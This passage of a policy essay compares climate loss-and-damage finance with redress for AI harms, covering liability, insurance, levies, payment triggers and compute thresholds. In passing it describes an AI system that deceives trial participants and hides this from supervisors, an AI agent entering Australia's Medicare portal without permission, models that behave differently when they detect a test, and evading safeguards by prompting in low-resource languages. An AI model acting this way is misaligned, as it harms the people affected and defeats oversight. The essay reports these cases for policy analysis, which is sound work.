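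Once a victim knows about the harm, tracing it to its source can be easier than in climate cases. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that economists can estimate how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does, though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. He expects the danger added by an AI developer's decision to be hard to measure, but he thinks investigators can more often trace a specific injury to a specific system. He therefore favours a tax for carbon and liability for AI.

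This holds best when a company runs the model on its own computers and keeps logs. If a criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, investigators may have only statistics. Suppose a country records 1,000 impersonation frauds a month before voice-cloning tools become common and 1,600 a month afterwards. The method that climate scientists use for floods gives:

attributable fraction = 1 − (1,000 ÷ 1,600) = 37.5%

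The estimate is wrong if something else changed in the same months, such as a rapid spread of mobile money. It also can't show which victims were the 600 extra ones or which model the gangs used. A court would struggle to award damages on that evidence, but a fund could pay every verified victim 37.5% of their loss.

Legislators can also make proof easier. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a company does not disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to disprove this. However, the directive covers only death, injury and damage to property or data, so it does not help a person who has simply lost money to a fraudster.

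### Who pays

In the climate talks, the island states' 1991 proposal set out who would pay and how to calculate each share. The rules of the 2022 Fund do neither, so contributors decide how much to give. An AI scheme could make one party strictly liable, finance a pool with a levy, or rely on voluntary contributions.

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Nuclear treaties place this liability on the reactor's operator, even if a supplier made the faulty part or terrorists caused the accident, so victims know whom to claim from. The operator must also have insurance. According to Tran, the Paris Convention, the main European treaty, requires at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together. In the United States, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026),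 insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar system for frontier developers. They alone would be liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and they would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators, because an insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to check a developer's safety measures.

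Redress through insurance depends on insurers being willing to sell the cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the usual conditions for insuring a risk, including accidental losses, a limit on the largest possible loss and a premium that both sides can accept. Harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice could meet them, but losses from a catastrophe caused by frontier AI have no obvious upper limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but that insurers are adding exclusions as losses grow.

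Critics object that nuclear technology, unlike AI, is under central control and has clear physical limits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) replies that this applies to nuclear weapons and that civilian power stations are a fairer comparison. The reply is only partly convincing, because a power station stays in one place under one operator, while several companies may train, modify and deploy an AI model. Making the developer liable would spare Tran's small chatbot firm, but the developer might then pay for decisions the firm made. When states drafted the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria raised a related objection that placing all liability on the operator lets other negligent parties escape it.

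Nuclear treaties normally send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. An AI agent may run on a server in Texas and cause damage in Canberra, so an AI treaty would have to let victims sue at home. They might then need an American court to enforce the judgment. Weil thinks a treaty on enforcing foreign judgments would help a great deal but may not be feasible.

A pooled fund can pay even if nobody finds the responsible party. When a tanker spills oil, the shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit, and an international fund covers further losses in its member states. Any company in those states that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year contributes to the fund. An AI fund could work the same way, but careful developers would pay for harm caused by careless ones unless the fund could recover money from a company at fault.

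Voluntary contributions can start first because they need no treaty or proof of responsibility, but they are also the least dependable. After three years, pledges to the climate Fund cover less than a third of what countries have requested. An AI company might give generously after a scandal, then stop when press coverage fades.

### How large a pool, and how to divide the bill

The designers of a fund can start from the damage or from the amount that payers will accept. Mongabay India describes a climate proposal by the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone that starts from the damage. They estimate that each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted by the mostly rich countries of the OECD causes about $130 of harm through heat deaths in low- and middle-income countries. At that rate, the OECD's 2022 emissions alone will cause at least $1.8 trillion of harm. Their payment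 scheme would cost $737 billion, far less than the estimated harm, and the two taxes they suggest would raise only about $500 billion a year.

AI has no unit equivalent to a tonne of emissions, so a fixed annual sum is more practical. Suppose states set it at $1 billion and divide it among three developers. The names and figures are invented.

| Developer | AI revenue | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
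| Ashby | $60 billion (60%) | 6 gigawatts (30%) |
| Brook | $30 billion (30%) | 8 gigawatts (40%) |
| Calder | $10 billion (10%) | 6 gigawatts (30%) |

Gigawatts measure the electricity that the companies' data centres can use, which is a rough guide to their computing power. Calder earns little because it gives its models away as open weights. If revenue and computing power count equally, each developer's share is:

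share = ½ × share of revenue + ½ × share of computing power

Ashby's share is half of 60% plus half of 30%, or 45%, so it pays $450 million. Other weights move the burden.

| Weight on revenue / computing power | Ashby pays | Brook pays | Calder pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | $600 million | $300 million | $100 million |
| 75% / 25% | $525 million | $325 million | $150 million |
| 50% / 50% | $450 million | $350 million | $200 million |
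| 25% / 75% | $375 million | $375 million | $250 million |
| 0% / 100% | $300 million | $400 million | $300 million |

If payments were based entirely on computing power instead of revenue, Ashby would pay half as much and Calder three times as much. Ashby would argue that computing power is the better measure because it shows who can build the most dangerous systems. Calder would answer that a company should pay according to its means. If the two measures had equal weight, Calder would pay 2% of its revenue and Ashby 0.75%. The island states' 1991 formula also mixed ability to pay with contribution to the problem, by combining national income with emissions.

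Neither measure shows how much harm a developer has caused. A company with excellent safeguards would pay the same as a reckless one of equal size. The levy would also do little to slow development. If Calder gave up half its computing power, its bill would fall by about $62 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of three gigawatts of data centres.

Companies could manipulate both inputs. A large technology company could record AI income under its advertising business, or rent computing power instead of owning it. The rules would need to set out how to count such income and rented computing power.

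### What triggers payment

The climate Fund's board decides on each request. Nepal's came outside the application window and needed a special meeting. Banerjee, Duflo and Greenstone propose releasing some payments automatically when the temperature in a region passes a set level. A farm worker could then stay at home on a dangerously hot day, knowing that the money would come. Such triggers work well because neither the payer nor the claimant controls the temperature.

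Few measurements of this kind exist for AI harm. A fund could pay any hospital whose computers had been down for 24 hours, but AI might not have contributed to the outage. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident. The fund could avoid these disputes by paying for every long outage regardless of cause, but developers would then object to covering outages caused by ordinary crime or broken cables. A reasonable compromise would be to make a small fixed payment as soon as the hospital proved the outage, and pay the rest if investigators found that AI had contributed.

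Trout's trigger includes events that could easily have caused a catastrophe. Someone would have to judge how close each event came to causing one, and the developer involved would have a strong incentive to call it harmless.

### Catastrophes too large to compensate

None of these pools could pay for a catastrophe caused by frontier AI. The developer would go bankrupt long before compensating everyone, and the courts might have stopped working. A developer that knows it can never pay the full damages also has too little reason to avoid the risk.

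Weil proposes to charge for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is:

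0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

The court awards $2 billion in punitive damages on top of compensation, so each participant receives an extra $20 million. Developers that expect such awards should spend more on safety before deploying a system.

The award may still be too low to make a developer bear the whole risk. If only one in ten deployments this dangerous led to a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for $2 billion of risk. The court would have to multiply the award by ten to correct this.

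American law is another obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to one. He argues that state courts or legislators could change the malice requirement, but the constitutional limit would be harder to remove.

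*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects, among other things, that estimates of catastrophic risk are very uncertain. If the jury in the drug case had put the chance at 0.02%, the award would have fallen from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has more information than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers regulation because the estimates are uncertain, although a regulator can order a safety test without putting an exact dollar figure on the danger, which a jury in Weil's scheme would have to do.

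Weil accepts that some dangers may also give no warning through smaller accidents. Developers might even train their systems to avoid the embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits, without making a catastrophe much less likely. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* instead proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, charge developers fees in advance, and return the money to the industry for safety research. The fees wouldn't depend on a near miss, but setting them would require a similar estimate of the risk.

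Weil rejects the American nuclear scheme as a model because it limits what an operator pays. He argues that AI developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes because nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, whereas engineers know how to make a reactor safe. Trout's capped liability is better at getting money to victims, while Weil's proposal is mainly meant to prevent harm. The $2 billion would go to the 100 trial participants, and people in Solomon Islands would benefit only if the payment made developers more careful.

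### Four test cases

Redress for the Medicare intrusion fails at the first step, because Australia could not have made a claim until OpenAI told it what had happened. A country with fewer cybersecurity staff would depend on the company even more. The later steps are easier, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agent, and the loss was mainly the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and Albanese called the direct effects minor.

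Strict liability suits this case best. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes the lawyer Blaine Hattie as saying that many criminal offences fit AI agents poorly because a prosecutor must prove what the company intended or knew. Strict civil liability would not require that proof. A pooled fund would make OpenAI's competitors share the cost, and a voluntary scheme would let OpenAI decide whether to pay.

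Australia's response has concentrated on penalties. The government is considering making it an offence for companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for this incident and that companies that report promptly in future should get some protection from penalties. That protection makes sense because a company that fears a large fine may not report an incident. But it should not exempt the company from paying compensation, or a private clinic could have to pay for its own repairs after an intrusion the company had admitted.

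A compensation claim for fraud committed with an open-weight model fails when the victim tries to trace the harm to its source. She can prove her loss from bank records, but the gang may be abroad and the developer has no log of how the gang used the model. Even if investigators identified the model, making its developer strictly liable for every misuse could end the free releases that many developing countries rely on. A fund financed by a levy handles these cases better because it can pay victims without identifying the model. To deter false claims, the fund would need to cap each payment and require victims to report the fraud to the police.

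Claims over disinformation fail even earlier. Weil classifies election interference as a harm that tort law cannot compensate. Neither a court nor a fund could easily determine what a voter or a country had lost.

Redress for job loss spread across an economy fails at the step of deciding who pays. Economists might eventually show how many call-centre jobs in the Philippines disappeared because of AI, and some employers could name the system they bought. But selling a cheaper service is lawful, and strict liability would not apply because there would be no accident or defect. A levy could still raise money, but the pool would be far too small. Paying $5,000 each to 200,000 workers in one country would use up the whole $1 billion.

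Providing money without assigning blame would be more workable. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps pay for retraining and job searches, usually when at least 200 people lose their jobs in a restructuring, whatever the reason for the restructuring. The money comes from the EU's common budget. The Philippines shares no such budget with the United States, where many of the companies selling AI are based.

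## Where the comparison breaks down

Greenhouse gas emissions have a recorded history, a common unit and one main effect, which builds up over decades. Developing states have relied on all of these features to argue for money for adaptation and for loss and damage. AI lacks most of them, so some climate arguments fail when states apply them to AI. Other differences between climate and AI are smaller than they look.

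### Responsibility for harm that has not happened

Researchers know roughly how much carbon dioxide each country has released since 1850, so they can calculate payments based on each country's responsibility. In *How to Equitably Scale Up Finance for the Loss and Damage Fund*, Aggarwal and Manimaran (2025) scored 150 countries on past emissions, ability to pay and vulnerability. They then divided a minimum yearly payment of about $60 billion, or 0.08% of output, among the 25 "most responsible" countries, using economic output, cumulative emissions and population. The United States would owe $22 billion of this.

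Nobody could draw up such a bill for a frontier AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Even the records of lesser AI harms are poor. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, reports more than 7,900 documented AI incidents in 2024, up from about 400 in 2019. Grey and Segerie cite another database that holds just over 1,000. Governments have done little to improve the record. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that ten of the twenty address incident reporting, but only three provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Tran warns that when harm is recorded, it can still be hard to trace each company's contribution.

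A state therefore can't claim that the frontier powers already owe it a debt for catastrophic risk. But climate claimants gained less from arguing that past emissions created a debt than the argument's prominence suggests. Developed countries never accepted past emissions as a legal basis for payment. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice treated a state's failure to take reasonable care as the wrongful act, and a state can fail to take reasonable care to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet.

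The precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm, might also support a duty to act early. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds fairly strong support for the principle in international law, but no settled answer on whether it requires states to act or only justifies them if they do. AI developers have a weaker claim to ignorance than early polluters had. The owner of a Victorian steelworks could not have known how his coal would affect Tuvalu, whereas leading AI companies have published their own warnings of catastrophe.

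### Four reasons to give some states heavier duties

The World Internet Conference report proposes to apply the climate convention's "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. It would assign duties according to a country's level of development, technical capacity and "governance foundation" (presumably the strength of its laws and regulators), but not according to past harm. Leading developers would assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and the parties affected would have a right to supervise them.

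These criteria conflict for China, the case that matters most. China is a developing country under the climate convention but a frontier power in AI, so its level of development would reduce its duties while its technical capacity would increase them. The report, whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, does not say which criterion should take priority.

The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries, including China, from having to cut their emissions, as Tech Policy Press' *After Paris, What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* notes. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any agreement with such an exemption. An AI treaty that excused China because of its income would probably fare no better in Washington. It would also leave out one of the two countries whose restraint matters most.

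Campaigners in developing countries use the same principle to ask for something else. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that two networks urged the first UN dialogue on AI to adopt it. They want global commitments to support AI infrastructure run by people in developing countries because, they argue, an unequal world economy has held back these countries' digital development. They also point to the cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water that these countries supply to the AI industry. Their claim is about the past, but it concerns underpaid contributions rather than injuries caused by AI. Part of the underpayment could be measured, for instance from the wages of people who label data.

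A treaty could base heavier duties on past harm, present capability, profit or means, and each suits a different duty.

- **Past harm** supports redress from whoever caused it. It has little bearing on a catastrophe that nobody has yet caused.
- **Present capability** supports duties to test and restrain frontier systems, since a state can restrain only the developers within its reach. It does not show who should pay for a Kenyan hospital's backup systems.
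- **Profit** supports payments for resilience, because a company that gains by exposing others to a risk should help to protect them. But a frontier developer can lose money for years while creating danger, so revenue would be a safer basis for the charge.
- **Means** supports general aid. Norway could afford to give a lot, but the case for asking it has almost nothing to do with AI.

In the climate talks, the different reasons for asking a country to lead mostly applied to the same countries. The largest past emitters were also rich, so governments could sign the 1992 Convention without agreeing on why developed countries should lead. For AI, the reasons apply to different countries. Norway is rich but has no frontier developer, while China is a middle-income country with several. Negotiators of an AI treaty would find it much harder to avoid agreeing on why certain countries should lead.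 Capability is the best basis for prevention duties because it covers both frontier powers, whatever their wealth or history.

### Which AI harms lie on one scale

The same warming causes all loss and damage, so each tonne of emissions a country avoids slightly reduces every later claim. Island states can therefore argue that if a regime fails to prevent warming, it should pay for the resulting damage.

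The argument works for AI only where an everyday harm and a catastrophe have the same cause. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause as well as by severity. The cause may be that people misuse a system, that a system pursues goals nobody intended, or that AI changes a society for the worse without any single system misbehaving. The table applies this idea to harms that developing states have named or already suffered.

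| Everyday harm | Severe form | Common cause | Would safeguards on frontier AI reduce both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a hospital's computers | Attack that disables a national power grid | Systems that find and exploit software flaws | Yes, while few people have such systems |
| AI agent enters a government portal without permission | Loss of human control | Systems that exceed their authority | Probably |
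| Voice-cloning fraud | Manipulation of a whole electorate | Convincing fake speech and text | Only slightly, because the tools are already cheap |
| Call-centre jobs lost | Mass unemployment | AI that does the work more cheaply | No, unless they slow AI in general |
| Poor answers in Hausa | Languages shut out of public services | Little training data and few paying customers | Mostly no |

Cyberattacks come closest to the climate pattern. A safeguard that stops a model from breaking into a hospital's network also helps protect the power grid, and a rise in small attacks is a warning of large ones. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal was minor, but the same kind of behaviour could be disastrous in a more capable system.

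A company that replaces its call centre with AI is using the system as its maker intended. Grey and Segerie count mass unemployment among the possible catastrophes, but testing whether models can help make bioweapons would do nothing to prevent it, and a safer, more reliable model might replace more workers.

Language exclusion could also get worse under strict prevention. If governments stopped companies from publishing model weights, a developer in Dakar could no longer download a new model and adapt it to Wolof. But part of the language problem also adds to the risk of catastrophe. Safeguards are weaker in languages with little training data, so someone who wants help with a weapon can try asking in one of them. Better safety training in Hausa would protect a patient in Kano and also make it harder to get around the safeguards this way.

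Some catastrophes may have no smaller, everyday version. A government that dealt only with the AI harms its citizens reported would learn of many cases of fraud, but it probably wouldn't address engineered pandemics until one had happened.

Climate harm isn't always easy to attribute or classify either. Sinking ground causes much of the flooding around Manila Bay, and Aggarwal and Manimaran note that no accounting standard separates adaptation from loss and damage. Developing states could also ask for help with job losses from AI as part of a wider package, but they would need a different justification, because they could not say that those losses resulted from a failure to prevent frontier catastrophe.

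### When nobody is left to compensate

Money can rebuild a house after a flood, but a redress fund cannot make up for the worst failures to prevent harm from AI. After human extinction, there would be nobody to pay or to be paid. Grey and Segerie's definition of an existential catastrophe also includes outcomes that people survive, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. No court could make such a regime compensate its victims.

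Most disasters would fall far short of this. Grey and Segerie set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million people affected. Paying each of them $1,000 would take $800 billion, while a compensation pool of $1 billion would give them $1.25 each. Yet societies have recovered from disasters of comparable scale, including the 1918 influenza, which killed between 50 and 100 million people. After a similar disaster, governments would need vaccines, food and emergency loans more than they would need a compensation tribunal.

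A fund makes more sense for smaller disasters. Suppose an attack carried out with AI closed a country's hospitals for a week and 60 patients died. That would count as catastrophic under California's law, but the victims could be identified, the losses could be measured, and the companies that might owe compensation would still be in business.

The limit on compensation therefore affects only the most extreme outcomes, but these are the ones a frontier treaty would exist to prevent. No state can accept the risk of extinction in return for a payment afterwards, so anything it is owed has to come beforehand. The supervisory rights in the World Internet Conference report are one possibility. Cai and Guan, in *The Differentiated Global South*, argue that representation matters less than the ability to evaluate models, regulate what governments buy, build datasets and obtain computing power. This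 applies to supervision too, since a right to see test results is of little use to Solomon Islands if nobody in its government can interpret them. Small states could share experts, much as Pacific states already pool observers on foreign tuna boats.

Differences in vulnerability also matter less when the risk is human extinction. Sea-level rise threatens Tuvalu far more than Germany, but extinction would threaten both equally. Disasters short of extinction would still do more harm in countries with weak hospitals and banks, so those countries have a good claim to resilience aid, though no better claim than Germany to protection from extinction.

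### The search for a common unit

Governments can add up emissions, compare countries and trade permits because they measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even this unit depends partly on convention. A tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide if its effect is measured over a century, and about 80 if it is measured over twenty years.

The nearest candidate for AI is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) argues that frontier training is easy enough to detect, count and locate for rules modelled on nuclear agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) proposes a treaty under which training above a set amount of compute would trigger oversight. Some laws already use such thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model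 trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

Regulators can use training compute to decide when a duty applies, but compute does not measure harm as tonnes of carbon dioxide do. Ten factories that emit a tonne each warm the planet as much as one that emits ten. But one training run of 10²⁶ calculations is more dangerous than ten of 10²⁵ if only the larger run produces a model that can design a virus. Two models trained with equal compute may also have very different safeguards, and copying a finished model requires no further training.

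The abilities that correspond to a given compute threshold also change over time. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months. After two years, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would produce a model that would once have needed 8 × 10²⁶. Regulators would have to divide the threshold by eight to keep covering the same abilities.

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) discusses permits for compute but concedes that "compute is not harm". Its more useful suggestion is to auction the permits and spend some of the revenue on auditing and testing in countries that cannot do it themselves. Compute could then help determine who pays, even though it does not measure how much damage anyone has done.

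Inspectors would also have to check the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Until those tools are ready, inspectors would have to rely on cruder evidence such as company records, chip sales and electricity use.

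Measured capability is more closely related to the danger. A test can show whether a model helps a novice to grow a pathogen or finds unknown flaws in software. But test results do not add up to a national total, and tests become too easy as models improve. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. According to the study of twenty jurisdictions, the middle powers have widely adopted the idea of regulating models by capability, but their rules differ in what triggers them and who must comply.

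A prevention treaty may not need a unit of harm. Nuclear inspectors decide what to look for using a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which they cannot rule out a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. They don't have to measure the damage a bomb would do. A compute threshold combined with capability tests could serve the same purpose for AI if states revised it often. They would need to because the danger of a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations depends on the year, whereas the danger of 8 kilograms of plutonium has not changed since 1970.

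### Thirty-one years against one

States agreed to create the Fund 31 years after Vanuatu's insurance proposal. AI has changed a great deal in far less time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. By May 2026, METR had added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure.

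That is roughly a sixteenfold increase in little more than a year. A correction to METR's method lowered some recent values by up to a fifth, and most of the tasks involve software, so the figures do not measure danger directly. Still, in about the same time, the committee that followed COP27 only wrote the rules for a fund the parties had already agreed to create. *Governing the Unprecedented* forecasts that AI could compress decades of risk into a few training cycles by 2027.

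The climate claimants' patience is therefore a poor model for AI. If states that asked for AI redress at Bletchley in 2023 also had to wait 31 years, they would get their fund in 2054, and it would have to cover AI systems that nobody can describe today.

But the 31 years mostly reflect how unwilling rich states were to pay. Governments can act much faster when they want to. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September, and it took effect in October. The convention, which the World Internet Conference report lists among its models for AI, required states to share information, which costs little. Governments could plausibly agree on rules for reporting AI incidents that quickly, but probably not on a compensation fund.

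Governments also do not have to wait for scientists to agree. Tech Policy Press points out that binding climate commitments had strong momentum at the first COP, in 1995, years before there was a strong scientific consensus. Even with this early start, the Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, did not take effect until 2005.

In one respect, delay on AI may be easier to repair than delay on climate. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so closing every coal plant tomorrow would not bring back the old climate. A company can withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Publishing weights is therefore the decision that most resembles emitting carbon dioxide.

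### The demand for more AI

Many developing states ask for more AI, whereas nobody at the climate talks asks for more warming. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) says that India and many other countries in the global South judge AI governance by who gets access to frontier models and on what conditions. According to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), the UN secretary-general has proposed a $3 billion fund intended to secure a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests a global AI hub modelled on the climate regime's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which helps developing countries obtain clean technology.

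There is therefore little reason to expect these states to support prevention as the island states support mitigation. AOSIS wants deep emissions cuts as well as money, because its members' land depends on those cuts. No comparable group of states has formed to demand limits on frontier AI.

The contrast is weaker if AI is compared with energy instead of warming. Developing states want a fair share of the remaining emissions, even though they do not want a hotter planet. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray 2021), a report on AI's climate impact, cites an older distinction between the "survival emissions" of poor communities and the "luxury emissions" of rich countries. A state that wants AI to read chest scans in rural clinics is making a similar argument. It wants a useful technology that richer countries already have, and it does not think others' fears should keep it poor.

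Emissions count against a limit that all countries share, but most uses of AI do not. Suppose the world can emit another 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before it passes an agreed temperature. India has about 18% of the world's people, so an equal share per person would give it 36 billion tonnes, enough for about twelve years at its present rate of roughly 3 billion a year. The other countries emit about 37 billion tonnes a year between them and would use up their 164 billion in less than five years. Giving one country more would leave less for the others. A Kenyan clinic that uses an existing AI model does not reduce how much other countries can safely use AI.

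A treaty could give developing countries wide access to tested AI systems while restricting the training of new ones. Climate negotiators had no such option in 1992, because most countries relied on coal for cheap electricity.

A state that wants its own frontier developer is in a position much closer to India's on emissions. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and these chances are independent. The total risk is:

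five developers: 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% a year

ten developers: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% a year

Both figures are alarming, but they are invented. If governments accepted no more than 5%, there would be room for five developers, and the United States and China would already have taken all five places. India could fairly object that this repeats what happened with coal, when countries that had grown rich by burning it told India to burn less.

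The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Belfield borrows from, dealt with a similar inequality. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return they got a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. An AI version would offer states access to existing systems if they stayed out of frontier development. More than half a century later, the nuclear powers still have their weapons, so a state offered such a bargain would have reason to ask for firm limits on the existing AI developers too.

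### What transfers from climate to AI

| Climate argument or practice | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| States must take care before harm occurs | Yes | The duty does not depend on past damage, though its exact content for AI is unsettled |
| Some states have heavier duties than others | Yes, on a different basis | Present capability identifies the states that can restrain frontier developers |
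| Vulnerable states need help to protect themselves | Yes | Weak hospitals, banks and regulators make survivable disasters worse |
| Past contribution creates a debt | In part | It fits documented harm and underpaid work, but not a future catastrophe |
| Failed prevention leads to the other harms | In part | It holds for cyberattacks and systems that exceed their authority, but not for job loss |
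| Money can follow harm | In part | A fund can help after limited disasters, but not after extinction |
| Each state deserves a fair share of a limited activity | In part | It fits frontier training, but not the ordinary use of existing models |
| One unit measures every state's contribution | No | Compute can trigger duties or set fees, but it does not measure harm |
| Claimants can build an institution over decades | No | The systems would change many times before the institution could pay |
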